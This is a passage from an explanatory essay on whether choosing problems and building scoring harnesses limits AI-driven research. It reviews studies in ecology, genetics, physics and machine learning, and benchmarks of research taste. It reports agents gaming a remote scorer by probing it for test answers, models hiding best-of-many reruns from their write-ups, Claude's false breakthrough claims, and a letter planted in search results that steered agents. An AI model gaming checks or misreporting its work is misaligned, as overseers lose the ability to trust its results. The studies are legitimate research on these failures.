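One of the 36 projects tested the neutral theory of biodiversity on a forest in Panama. The ecologist Stephen Hubbell proposed in 2001 that tree species might become more or less common purely by chance. In this theory, the differences between species don't matter, and birth, death and migration happen at random. In 2005, Rampal Etienne derived an equation for the probability of any particular mix of species if the theory is true.

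A toy version shows what such an equation computes. Trees join a plot one at a time. If *j* trees are already there, the next one belongs to a new species with probability 1/(1 + *j*), and otherwise it copies the species of a randomly chosen tree. After three trees, the probabilities are:

- 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 that all three belong to one species
- 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 that all three differ
- 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2 that two match and one differs

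The last line is a sum because the odd tree can arrive third or earlier. A real plot has enormously many possible histories, and Etienne's equation must also account for migration from the surrounding forest. *The Grind Makes the Scientist* (Zinner, 2026) reports Schwartz as saying that for twenty years the calculation had required too much computation to do at scale, although ecologists had other ways to test the theory. BootLoops uses an exact rule that relates the probability of one set of counts to the probabilities of others.

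Claude applied the method to census data from Barro Colorado Island, one of the most closely studied tropical forests in the world. The mix of species there changes 4.5 times faster than neutral theory allows.

Chance changes a forest slowly when populations are large. Suppose a species has 1,000 trees, and between two censuses about 100 die and about 100 young trees replace them. Random variation in those two numbers would typically change the total by about 14 trees. If many species change by much more than that, something must be favouring some of them over others, at least for a while.

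Schwartz took the result to James O'Dwyer, a plant biologist and expert on neutral theory. O'Dwyer admired the method but expected most ecologists to be indifferent, because they already knew that real forests don't follow the theory exactly. Other work in the field fits that reaction. In *Resolving non-neutrality across scales in a hyperdiverse tropical forest*, Zgaga, Villegas and colleagues (2026) followed 100 common species through eight censuses of the same forest. As the title suggests, they treat departures from neutrality as something to explain.

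O'Dwyer suggested a better use for the calculation. If Claude could work out exactly how much change chance would produce, it could subtract that amount and study the remainder for the effects of competition and natural selection. DeepTech reports that this led to a simple model of tree life histories that fits the data well, and that the group is trying to extend it to other forests.

### Who supplied the importance

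Much the same happened in population genetics. Claude found an exact solution to a 1992 formula for how natural selection shapes rare mutations, and applied it to DNA from about 730,000 people. Schwartz wrote to three biologists before he found a collaborator, his Harvard colleague Michael Desai. Desai approved of the mathematics but thought the question had limited value, and proposed studying pairs of neighbouring mutations instead.

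Claude then analysed 5.7 billion pairs in the genomes of 113 Gambian people. Gene conversion, in which one stretch of DNA overwrites a similar one, could explain about 95% of the departure from the standard model of ancestry. This matters beyond the original formula because nearly all classic statistical methods that use linked mutations ignore gene conversion.

In physics, Claude often made false claims of a breakthrough, and Schwartz could recognise them. In other fields, he didn't know enough to object. Almost all the specialists he asked said that the calculation was correct but the result was not very interesting. The exact checks worked as well in ecology as in physics, but Schwartz's sense of which questions mattered did not extend beyond physics. He had roughly one collaborator per field, so the number of willing experts probably limited how many of the 36 projects became useful.

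This is good evidence that problem selection was scarce, although the toolkit helped greatly with one part of it, finding solvable questions. Claude could find many of these, but experts picked out the important ones. O'Dwyer and Desai did so by changing the question after they had seen a first answer. A list of good problems drawn up beforehand might not have included either final project.

Readers know both men's opinions mainly from the account Schwartz published on Anthropic's website. He also worked as a contractor for the company on a project with two economists. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) describes running a model on the data and code behind 4,452 economics articles. The workflow flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices, though a discrepancy can be a single mismatched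 number and need not undermine a conclusion. It also made calculations in 496 articles more than ten times faster and developed extensions of 923. The researchers needed fewer experts to identify worthwhile questions for this project, because the original authors and the journals had already judged the questions worth an article.

The supply of people who can make these judgements may depend on the work that models are taking over. Zinner argues that what students learn from doing a research assignment is harder to replace than the assignment. Schwartz was relieved to hand curve fitting and plot debugging to Claude, but he similarly points out that graduate students learn much of their trade by doing these tasks.

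### A target named in advance

Testing a tool on problems chosen to suit it shows little about what it can do with problems chosen for other reasons. Matt von Hippel, a former theoretical physicist who now writes about science, proposed a test using problems that were not chosen to suit AI. In *It Only Counts When AI Gets to My Field* (4 gravitons, August 2026), he named several longstanding problems in his old specialty and said he would take notice if AI solved them.

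von Hippel (2026), in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, explains that he wanted a problem that was hard because of the amount of computation. Nobody knows how hard an idea is to find until somebody finds it, whereas the difficulty of a long calculation seemed easier to judge. One of his targets was a nine-loop amplitude, which describes how particles scatter, in a highly symmetric theory called N = 4 super-Yang–Mills. Anthropic staff read the post, and within about a month Claude had computed the amplitude.

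Von Hippel had expected the problem to take either a great deal of computing power or a new technique. In 4 gravitons' *It Got to My Field* (2026), he says it needed neither, because earlier papers had set out a clear recipe. The job cost about $1,000, with at least 90% spent on running the language model and the rest on the calculation. Another group got most of the result at around the same time with much less help from AI.

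Von Hippel named the target before anyone knew whether a model could reach it, so nobody could have picked it afterwards from a list of successes. Anthropic did choose which of his problems to attempt, so there was still some selection. It also paid him for his article, and he has not seen the logs of the run. But the company used a publicly available system, so other physicists can try similar calculations and would soon notice if it had exaggerated.

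The result is stronger evidence that a model can carry out a known method than that it can find a new one. The field already had both the question and the method, but needed someone to do a long and difficult calculation. A model that does this for $1,000 is useful to any physicist who has a known method still to be carried out.

It also supports Tao's complaint that nobody can tell which problems are still hard, even when the difficulty is computational and the person judging it has worked in the field. As Tao feared, publicly naming a good problem was enough to attract an AI company. Von Hippel had assumed that Anthropic would talk to the physicists working on the problem before trying to solve it. The company contacted one of them only afterwards, and von Hippel has asked it to contact physicists first if it attempts any of the other problems.

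## Machine-learning research with and without a fixed score

Machine learning allows a closer comparison than physics does, because some of its problems come with a score and others don't. Researchers can score a new model by running it on a test, but they have no ready-made score for questions such as whether a model's personality breaks down into separate traits. If evaluation harnesses are what limits AI-driven research, agents should do well on the scored problems and badly on the others.

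### One file, one score and five minutes

In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a program in which an agent tries to improve the training of a small language model. It needs only one GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI models. The agent works in a loop:

1. It reads the training script, a file of about 630 lines, and changes something in it.
2. It runs the script, which trains a new model for exactly five minutes.
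3. A separate program scores the model on text that was not in the training data.
4. If the score has improved, the agent saves the change. Otherwise it restores the previous version and tries something else.

According to techntrek (2026), the agent can change anything in the script, including the model's size and how its parameters are adjusted. It cannot change the data loading, install new packages or edit the evaluation harness. It runs about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight.

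The score is the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of the unseen text, so lower is better. Verdent explains that this measure doesn't depend on the model's vocabulary. Suppose the text is 1,000 bytes long. A model that splits it into 250 pieces and needs 4 bits for each uses 1 bit per byte. A model with a larger vocabulary might split it into 200 pieces and need 5 bits for each, also 1 bit per byte. A score per piece would make the second model look worse, though both predict the text equally well.

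The five-minute limit makes the experiments comparable, but it also determines what counts as an improvement. A change that slows learning at first but produces a better model after a day of training would not count.

Luck matters too, because two runs of the same script can get slightly different scores. If an agent tried 100 changes that made no difference, the best would typically score about 2.5 standard deviations better than the average. If the agent kept that change, it would compare later changes with a lucky score and might reject small but real improvements.

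An early comparison of agents with human experts on scored tasks was RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering problems with time limits from the evaluation group METR. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* cites a May 2026 report in which agents from the company Prime Intellect beat the human baseline in a race to train a model about as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

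### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents a less routine problem. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. To study this, researchers train a strong model using answers from a weaker one, some of which are wrong. They want the strong model to do as well as if it had learned from correct answers. The score is the share of the performance gap the method recovers:

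PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score with correct answers − teacher's score)

If the teacher gets 60% of the test right and the student would get 80% after training on correct answers, a method that brings the student to 65% has a PGR of 0.25.

In the main task, the models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

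The comparison favored the agents, which worked for 800 hours in total, while the two researchers would have worked about 112 hours at eight hours a day. The agents could also invent new methods, whereas the researchers were tuning known ones. But the agents' work cost only about $22 an hour, so a laboratory could easily buy more of it.

The best method also worked on mathematics and coding data, but another worked on mathematics and failed on coding. The team then tried one of the better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, and the score rose by half a point, which could have been noise. The team suspects that a better way of querying the model might have helped.

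People supplied the problem, the score, and a different, vaguely described research direction for each agent. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on a few approaches, such as training the strong model on its own predictions, and their final score was lower. The agents also did much worse when Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance, because many of the ideas sounded good but failed in practice.

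Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, is moving from proposing and executing ideas to designing evaluations. This is close to the claim that evaluation harnesses are a binding constraint. The paper gives less support to the claim that problem selection is one too, since the team says it already had far more exciting research directions than researchers to pursue them.

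### How the agents gamed the score

The team had kept the correct test answers off the agents' computers. An agent sent its predictions to a remote program, which returned the PGR, with no limit on the number of submissions. An agent could therefore find a correct answer by submitting the same predictions twice with one answer changed and seeing which version scored higher. The agents did this for the five test examples they were least sure about.

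They also found other ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- In mathematics, the most common answer to a question was often correct, so the agents could ignore the weak teacher.
- In coding, they worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models tended to be right. They also wrote tests and ran the solutions.
- They trained models from many random starting points, kept the luckiest and used it to train the next generation.

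The researchers had not predicted any of this, and the agents found new tricks after each repair. Limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when agents were allowed around ten over hundreds of hours of work, which is too few to be practical. Under looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and still cheated. In mathematics and coding, harder test questions didn't expose the shortcuts because the same patterns occurred in those questions too. The team recommends testing methods on entirely new datasets.

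In a follow-up from August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, built a harness that was harder to game. Their agents, which ran Claude Opus 4.8, tried to correct ten faults in small models, such as deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). The harness had several protections:

- The agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of answers, and never saw the test questions. They could no longer change one answer at a time.
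- The score combined three to five benchmarks for each fault.
- A separate check disqualified any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.
- Another copy of Claude read the code before each run. It rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
- A hidden benchmark, which the agents didn't know about, tested whether the improvement was real.

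The score was the geometric mean of the results on the separate benchmarks, so the agents had to improve on every one. A method that closed 90% of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero, even though its ordinary average would be 60%. A method that closed 60% of the gap on all three would score 60%.

For all ten faults, the method with the best score also improved the model on the hidden benchmark. When the agents had only one benchmark to optimise, their improvements did not carry over. This is good evidence that the harness was a limiting input, because the same kind of agent produced more useful methods when given a broader score.

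Chen, Wen and Kirchner also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas and gave them up to eight hours. The researchers covered seven of the ten faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

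Starting the agents from a researcher's idea did not improve their results. Once people had chosen the fault and the benchmarks, the agents apparently did not need help choosing a method. By contrast, AlphaEvolve did much better with expert advice, and Wen and colleagues found that vague directions helped.

### Questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents worked on the questions behind two unpublished papers, with no score to optimise. One question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into traits and control each by changing the model's parameters. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is losing accuracy because the data have changed.

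Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate budget for GPUs. The original authors advised on how much computing the question needed. They later scored the agents' two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem themselves, although nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a survey question beforehand expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. The authors also thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled their own.

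The agents had trouble deciding whether those hypotheses had failed. In the personality project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. It then argued that no detector of the kind it wanted could exist. Viet Nguyen, who wrote one of the original papers, called this "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful tests.

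The detector project shows how hard it can be for an agent to supply its own harness. A detector must flag changes that make the model less accurate and ignore harmless ones, so testing it requires examples of both. The agent made most of its examples by altering existing data. Its detector scored 0.76 on these, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only 0.60 on data that had changed in the real world. If people had given the agent a good set of real examples at the start, it would have had a score that better reflected real-world performance.

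The agents got feedback from AI reviewers but used it poorly. Their own review program never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds and raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents relied too heavily on an outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also warns against trusting that reviewer on its own.

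Unlike Wen and colleagues' agents, these agents did not cheat in any way the researchers could find. They started with attractive claims and dropped them when the evidence was weak. They may have had less reason to cheat, because cheating would not have raised a score.

Conference reviewers could in principle judge research that has no fixed score, but they are not very consistent. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A company can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. Trehan and Chopra (2026) avoided this in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* by reporting all four of their attempts to have agents write a paper. Three failed during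 implementation or evaluation, and a venue that required AI systems as first authors accepted the fourth.

### Agents that had a score and still failed

The evidence so far fits the claim, since agents succeeded when they had a good score to optimize and failed when they didn't. Two other studies complicate the claim, because their agents had both a problem and a score and still did badly.

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) took five award-winning papers from 2025 and removed the new method from each one's code, but kept the data, the existing methods and the original scoring program. An agent had to devise its own method and could run the scorer at any time. The tasks came from different areas, including reinforcement learning and the analysis of texts about materials.

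An agent running GPT-5 made three attempts at each task and beat the existing methods in only one of the 15 attempts. In that attempt it also beat the method from the paper, so it could do very good work but rarely did. It completed only 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. Any valid result, however poor, counts as completing a sub-task, so most of the time the agent had no valid result to score. It was impatient, managed its time badly and was overconfident in weak ideas. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 were similarly unreliable.

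These agents typically had 12 to 24 hours and $10 to $20 per run, much less than Wen and colleagues' agents had. More time alone might not have helped, since performance levelled off after about nine hours.

*ResearchGym* also provides some direct evidence that harnesses are scarce. Garikaparthi and colleagues say that reliable grading is the main bottleneck in adding a task, because each scorer has to reproduce the original paper's evaluation faithfully. They began with 1,387 papers, narrowed them to 90 with a language model and simple rules, and kept five. They also rejected papers for reasons other than grading, such as needing too much computing power.

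InnovationEval, a test from Epoch AI, uses newer models and a much larger budget. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a better way of training a language model after its initial training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

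Fable 5 found nothing that helped. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. The figure dropped to 15% after Owen and Bye accounted for the slowdown and excluded gains that fell outside the rules. Even that improvement seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned.

When Fable 5 and Sol struggled, they repeatedly ran nearly the same training and reported the best scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, while Sol's write-up left them out. The best of 20 runs of a useless method would typically score almost two standard deviations above the average. A person therefore has to check the agents' work even when there is a score, which reduces the benefit of having one.

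### Missing scores, harder problems and older models

| Study | Model | Did the agents have a score? | Resources | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | 800 agent-hours, $18,000 | PGR of 0.97, against 0.23 for two researchers |
| Chen, Wen and Kirchner | Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes | Five agents for up to 48 hours per fault | Beat the best human idea on seven faults out of seven |
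| Kirgis and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | No | Six days and $3,000 per paper, plus GPUs | Both papers rejected |
| Garikaparthi and colleagues | GPT-5 | Yes | 12 to 24 hours, $10 to $20 per run | Beat existing methods in 1 run of 15 |
| Owen and Bye | Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 3,000 GPU-hours per model | At most 15% of the human method's improvement |

Weaker models can't explain the whole gap between the scored and unscored tasks, because Opus 4.8 did well in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's study and badly in Kirgis and colleagues'. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different agent harness, and found nearly all the same failures. Better reasoning did help, though. In trial runs with Opus 4.8's reasoning switched off, the papers were so poor that the team didn't send them to the original authors.

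A lack of money doesn't explain the failures either, since both Opus agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Sol, however, ran out of money in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

The effect of the task's length is harder to separate from the effect of the missing score. Wen and colleagues' agents worked for five days, almost as long as Kirgis and colleagues', but Wen's agents could train a model and get a score within a couple of hours. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents started a new session for each method and kept only a file of what they had tried. A score lets an agent split a long project into many short ones. Otherwise, the agent has to remember why it abandoned an idea on the first day and judge on the fifth whether to return to it.

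The human work that the agents were compared with also varied widely. The agents beat a week of human tuning and a set of ideas that researchers couldn't revise, but they mostly fell short of published methods that had already succeeded. These different comparisons could explain much of the difference in results among the four scored studies. Kirgis and colleagues' agents also faced a high standard, since their papers had to be good enough for a leading conference.

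A cleaner test would give the same model the same question and budget twice, once with a good scorer and once with no scorer. None of the five studies did this. Chen, Wen and Kirchner came closest when they compared several benchmarks with one, but they were comparing a good score with a poor one.

The evidence therefore supports the limited claim that a better harness can make agents' work more useful, and that agents may not be able to build a good one for an open-ended question. But *ResearchGym* and InnovationEval count against the stronger claim that problem selection and harnesses are the binding constraint. In both, people had supplied the problem and the scorer, and the agents still couldn't reliably find a good method, so a better model would have raised output.

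*ResearchGym* tested models that are now well out of date, so its low success rate may no longer hold. InnovationEval tested newer ones. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, which should have made the task much easier. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original, even though Fable 5.1 and Astra had probably seen it, and Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the paper. Owen and Bye take this as a sign that coming up with ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks.

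That may be compatible with Kirgis and colleagues' praise for the agents' engineering, since running hundreds of experiments without crashing is easier than getting a new training method to work, which can depend on many small choices. InnovationEval also covers only one method so far. Kirgis and colleagues say Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which may have affected its result.

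In November 2026, the company Synthetic Sciences tested five models on FrontierML, a set of 25 machine-learning challenges. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reports that agents had 12 hours and powerful GPUs, and had to design their own experiments and measures of success. All five models fell below the target. The same month, Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none met the standard it expects of employees. Not all of those tasks were machine-learning research, but the results suggest that even the newest models struggle with work that doesn't come with a test.

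## Tests of whether models can choose good projects

Work that doesn't come with a test begins with someone choosing what to do. If models learned to choose well, problem selection would stop being scarce, and the claim about binding constraints would apply only to the evaluation harness. Several groups have tried to measure how close models are to having this ability, which they all call research taste but define differently. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as judgement about what to read, which problems to pursue and which methods to try. TastyBench, an earlier test, splits it into a strategic part (choosing which mountain to climb) and a tactical part (choosing the route).

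Nobody has a list of the projects that were worth doing, so tests of whether models can choose good projects rely on proxies, such as expert preferences or the number of citations a paper later received. The value of the results depends largely on how well those proxies reflect a project's worth.

### Predicting what researchers prefer

*TASTE*, a benchmark built at Anthropic, tests whether a model can identify which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher preferred. Baig, Joren and Benton began with 93 proposals that researchers had written for Anthropic's four-month fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted these proposals, then wrote new proposals in response to the questions. After several rounds of filtering, 45 questions remained, with three proposals for each.

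Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, judged the proposals. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time safety researcher) and recorded how confident they were. They then met in pairs, argued over their disagreements and revised their scores.

The first scores were a very poor answer key. When a researcher preferred one proposal to another, researchers outside that pair agreed 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After the discussions, agreement was 68% for the judgements researchers held with strong confidence.

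That rise seems to have come from discussion and confidence together, perhaps because talking showed people when they had misread something. Neither was enough alone, since agreement was only 49% across all the revised judgements and only 59% among confident judgements made before anyone talked. But the 59% and 68% figures for confident judgements each rest on about 60 or 70 comparisons, so the difference between them could easily be luck.

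For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals where one confident researcher's scores differed by at least two points, and they limited how often any proposal could appear. That left 92 pairs, on which other researchers' scores matched the answer key 77% of the time.

### How the models did

The published scores cover 19 models released up to about August 2026. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, with 60% at maximum reasoning effort and 48% at low effort. All the other models scored within the range expected from guessing.

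Fable 5 may not be much of an exception, because the best of 19 models guessing on 92 pairs would typically get about 60%. However, Fable 5 also improved with effort when it scored proposals one at a time, from 46% to 58%, and no other model improved in both formats. Luck is a less likely explanation for that, although both formats use the same pairs.

The models favoured proposals that closely answered the question. They had the same instructions as the researchers, which were to judge the idea and not worry about how well it fitted the question, but they mostly failed to follow them. When both proposals answered the same question, the models based their choice on the question in 42% of their explanations, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on the same-question pairs, though there were only 18 such pairs. Swapping the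 order of the proposals also moved a model's stated probability by up to 25 points.

The way Baig and colleagues produced the proposals may also have made the test harder for the models. Opus 4.6 graded its own drafts and discarded the ones it rated lower, so the remaining proposals probably differ most in ways that Opus 4.6 could not detect. A model might do better on a less filtered set of ideas, where some are obviously bad.

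### What an answer key with 77% agreement can show

Suppose that every pair has a right answer, and that each researcher independently finds it with probability *p*. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

An agreement of 77% implies that *p* is about 0.87. The answer key would then be wrong on 13% of the pairs, so a model with perfect judgement would score 87%, and a model as good as one of these researchers would score 77%. With only 92 pairs, chance alone moves a score by about four points in either direction. The test can therefore show that today's models are worse than experts, but it could barely distinguish a model as good as an expert from a flawless one.

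The calculation also assumes that researchers make independent mistakes. If they share a fashionable but mistaken belief about which techniques work, they will agree with one another, and a model that reproduces it will score well. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 answers, so the test partly measures how well a model predicts that person's answers.

The 92 pairs are also the easy cases. Of the 353 comparisons made after discussion, only 65 began with a strongly confident judgement. Experts agreed on the others no more often than chance, so those comparisons provide no standard for grading a model.

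People shown the same proposals mostly disagreed about which were better, which casts some doubt on the idea that people have a scarce ability that models lack. But choosing between 200-word summaries, sometimes outside one's own specialty, is a small part of research taste. The ecologist and the geneticist improved Schwartz's projects by changing the question after seeing a first answer, which no test of this kind allows.

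### Predicting citations

TastyBench uses citations instead of the expert opinion that TASTE uses. Its developers collected 200 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models, each with at least 20 citations. They kept the 38 that improved algorithms for mathematics, coding or reasoning, and ranked them by how quickly they gained citations in the first 15 months after publication.

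A language model then extracted the core idea from each abstract, and a judge model compared the ideas in pairs. The developers turned the judge's choices into a ranking with the Elo system used in chess. A judge's score is the correlation between its ranking and the citation ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 did about as badly as weaker models with each of the three prompts the developers used. Giving the models summaries of 300 to 400 words hardly helped. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.525 when given the whole introduction and methods section, but those sections often discuss how the work turned out, so the model was no longer judging an untested idea. The models' failure is more surprising because they came out in 2025 and may well have trained on papers that cited some of the 38.

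The developers chose citation velocity because it needs no experts and favours methods that many other researchers can quickly use. They also call it flawed. A paper can gain citations because its authors are famous or its topic is fashionable, and an important idea that catches on slowly would rank low. The developers required 20 citations, which removed the failures, so a judge had to rank successes, although spotting failures is the more useful skill. With 38 papers, any correlation below about 0.3 could be chance. No person took the test, so it can't show that models have worse taste than researchers, only that they aren't far better.

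One reader of the TastyBench results suggested giving a model a problem from just after its training ended and checking whether it proposes the solution that later worked. *IdeaTaste* does something similar for whole research fields.

### Predicting what a field does next

Zhong and colleagues had agents search the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and write more than 90,000 proposals. The team compared these with papers published in the same areas between January and August 2026. A language model summarised each document in five parts, including its problem, motivation, approach and research plan, and another judged which parts two documents shared. Because even people in the same field rarely have the same idea, the team used how well the 2026 papers matched one another as the baseline.

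The agents reached about 26% of that level for the literature they cited and 18% for their ideas. They found the right problems much more often than the right approaches. For example, some language models are made of many separate "experts", and loading one that isn't in memory takes time. In a 2026 paper, researchers retrained the part of the model that picks experts so that it would reuse recent ones. An agent identified the same problem but proposed leaving the model unchanged, predicting which experts it would need, and loading them early. Writing up to 17 times as many proposals closed little of the gap.

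Matching what people did is a questionable definition of taste. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the most human ideas, but expert reviewers rated its proposals lowest.

Those reviews are more useful than the matching scores. Eleven reviewers read 192 documents, half of them 2026 papers and half proposals, without knowing which was which. On a scale of 0 to 100:

| | 2026 papers | Agents' proposals |
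|---|---|---|
| Presentation | 63 | 58 |
| Contribution | 54 | 45 |
| Feasibility | 75 | 64 |
| Expected success | 71 | 50 |
| Overall | 49 | 39 |

The proposals with no human counterpart did worst on expected success, at 47, so they don't look like good ideas that people had overlooked. But the comparison favours people, because most authors test an approach before publishing it and drop it if it fails, while the agents proposed ideas that nobody had tried. The six models were also mostly small and cheap. The best of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, beat the human papers on contribution and came within three points of them overall.

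Zhong and colleagues conclude that models can find the directions a field cares about but have trouble turning them into workable plans. Similarly, the models in InnovationEval couldn't find a good method for problems that people had supplied. If that holds for stronger models, the scarce skill in problem selection is the tactical judgement needed after choosing a topic, more than the choice itself. People who call problem selection the binding constraint tend to count that judgement as execution.

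Models given a topic can still fall short on originality. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which 35 human laboratories chose topics and ran 936 agents. The agents were good at finding errors but had few new ideas, and Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that they still needed human guidance.

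### When many agents choose at once

Even if a model had excellent taste, a thousand copies of it would tend to pick the same project. *Dear autonomous researcher* (Fantl, 2026) reports that Averroes Labs asked 120 agents to pick an AI safety project each. Their picks overlapped about as much as if they had chosen at random from only roughly 60 equally popular projects. With a weighted random draw, the equivalent number of projects rose to about 890.

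The second number is larger than the number of agents, so it must be the effective size of the pool they drew from, not a count of the projects they picked. If each agent draws at random from 60 equally likely projects, 120 agents will cover about 52 different ones. With a pool of 890, they will cover about 112, so the remedy roughly doubles the number of projects under way. The effect is much larger with more agents, since 1,200 would cover all 60 projects in the small pool and about 660 in the large one.

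The remedy works like this:

1. The agent divides its field into five to ten options and lists two or three example projects under each.
2. It gives each option a weight for how much promising work the option contains, ignoring how crowded it seems.
3. It draws one option with a real random number generator, because models can't reliably pick at random in their heads.
4. It divides that option in the same way and repeats the process until it reaches a single project.

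The draw itself spreads the agents out, since agents that made the list and then picked their favourite were not clearly more spread out than agents with no help.

Averroes Labs could not measure what an agent loses by giving up its first choice. The TASTE scores suggest that the loss may be small, because if a model ranks proposals hardly better than chance, its first choice is little better than the others. For the same reason, the weights in step 2 may be worth little. The draw is also limited to projects that the agent thought to list. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that never proposed several directions its instructions had spelled out. After one bold experiment failed, it kept to safe ones even when the rules allowed another risk.

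Fantl also tested how to get agents to adopt the method by planting a letter about it in the search results of about 5,300 agents. A better title raised the share of GPT-6 Astra agents that followed the letter from 4 in 20 to 15 in 16. Agents tended to follow the letter when it was phrased as advice and ignore it when it was phrased as orders. This is useful to Averroes Labs, but it also means that an ordinary web page can change what many agents work on.

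Crowding measurably reduces what agents achieve. *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* finds that agents with more varied ideas do better on the machine-learning competitions of MLE-bench. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that a swarm with ten times as many agents achieves only what one agent would with three to five times as many tokens. Economists call this "stepping on toes". Ord's estimate is for agents sharing a task, and agents that choose projects separately and cannot see one another could waste more.

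Letting agents see one another's choices doesn't necessarily make those choices more varied. In *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (2026), agents that saw what earlier agents had chosen to read picked fewer papers and concentrated more heavily on the favourites. Designers have to use the shared information to steer agents away from popular choices. *Agora* (2026) ranks ideas for follow-up partly by how few other agents have described something similar. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) gives agents roles such as maverick and skeptic, and has a panel of AI judges award grants. The judge that scored boldness gave much lower marks than the others, and the designers don't yet know whether the proposals were timid or the judge was too harsh.

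### Do people spread out better?

Fantl's letter says that people spread out far more than agents do. But people also crowd, and in computer science they seem to be doing so increasingly. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied 7.2 million papers published between 1990 and 2025. They used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly the papers' main keywords were distributed each year. The coefficient is 0 when every keyword is equally common and close to 1 when a few account for nearly everything. It was flat until 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in eight years.

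Lu and colleagues also counted about 919,000 moves by researchers between subfields, 54% of them into AI. That share is less striking given that AI already produced 40% to 55% of the papers in the later years, but AI gained more researchers than it lost in every year of the study.

Lu and colleagues' central argument is that after a breakthrough, the number of ideas in use rises towards a new ceiling and then drops below it. The drop was modest after AlexNet, the image-recognition model of 2012, and severe after the Transformer. They think each success draws people away from the neglected ideas that the next breakthrough would have combined. They found the same cycle in structural biology.

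The narrowing of attention is easier to accept than this explanation. The study counts a noun as an "idea" if it appears in at least ten papers in each of two successive years. A new idea expressed in old words therefore doesn't count, and an idea that has only been renamed can look as if it has been abandoned. Lu and colleagues say that too little time has passed since large language models appeared to draw a definite conclusion. Crowding can also be sensible when one approach works much better than the rest.

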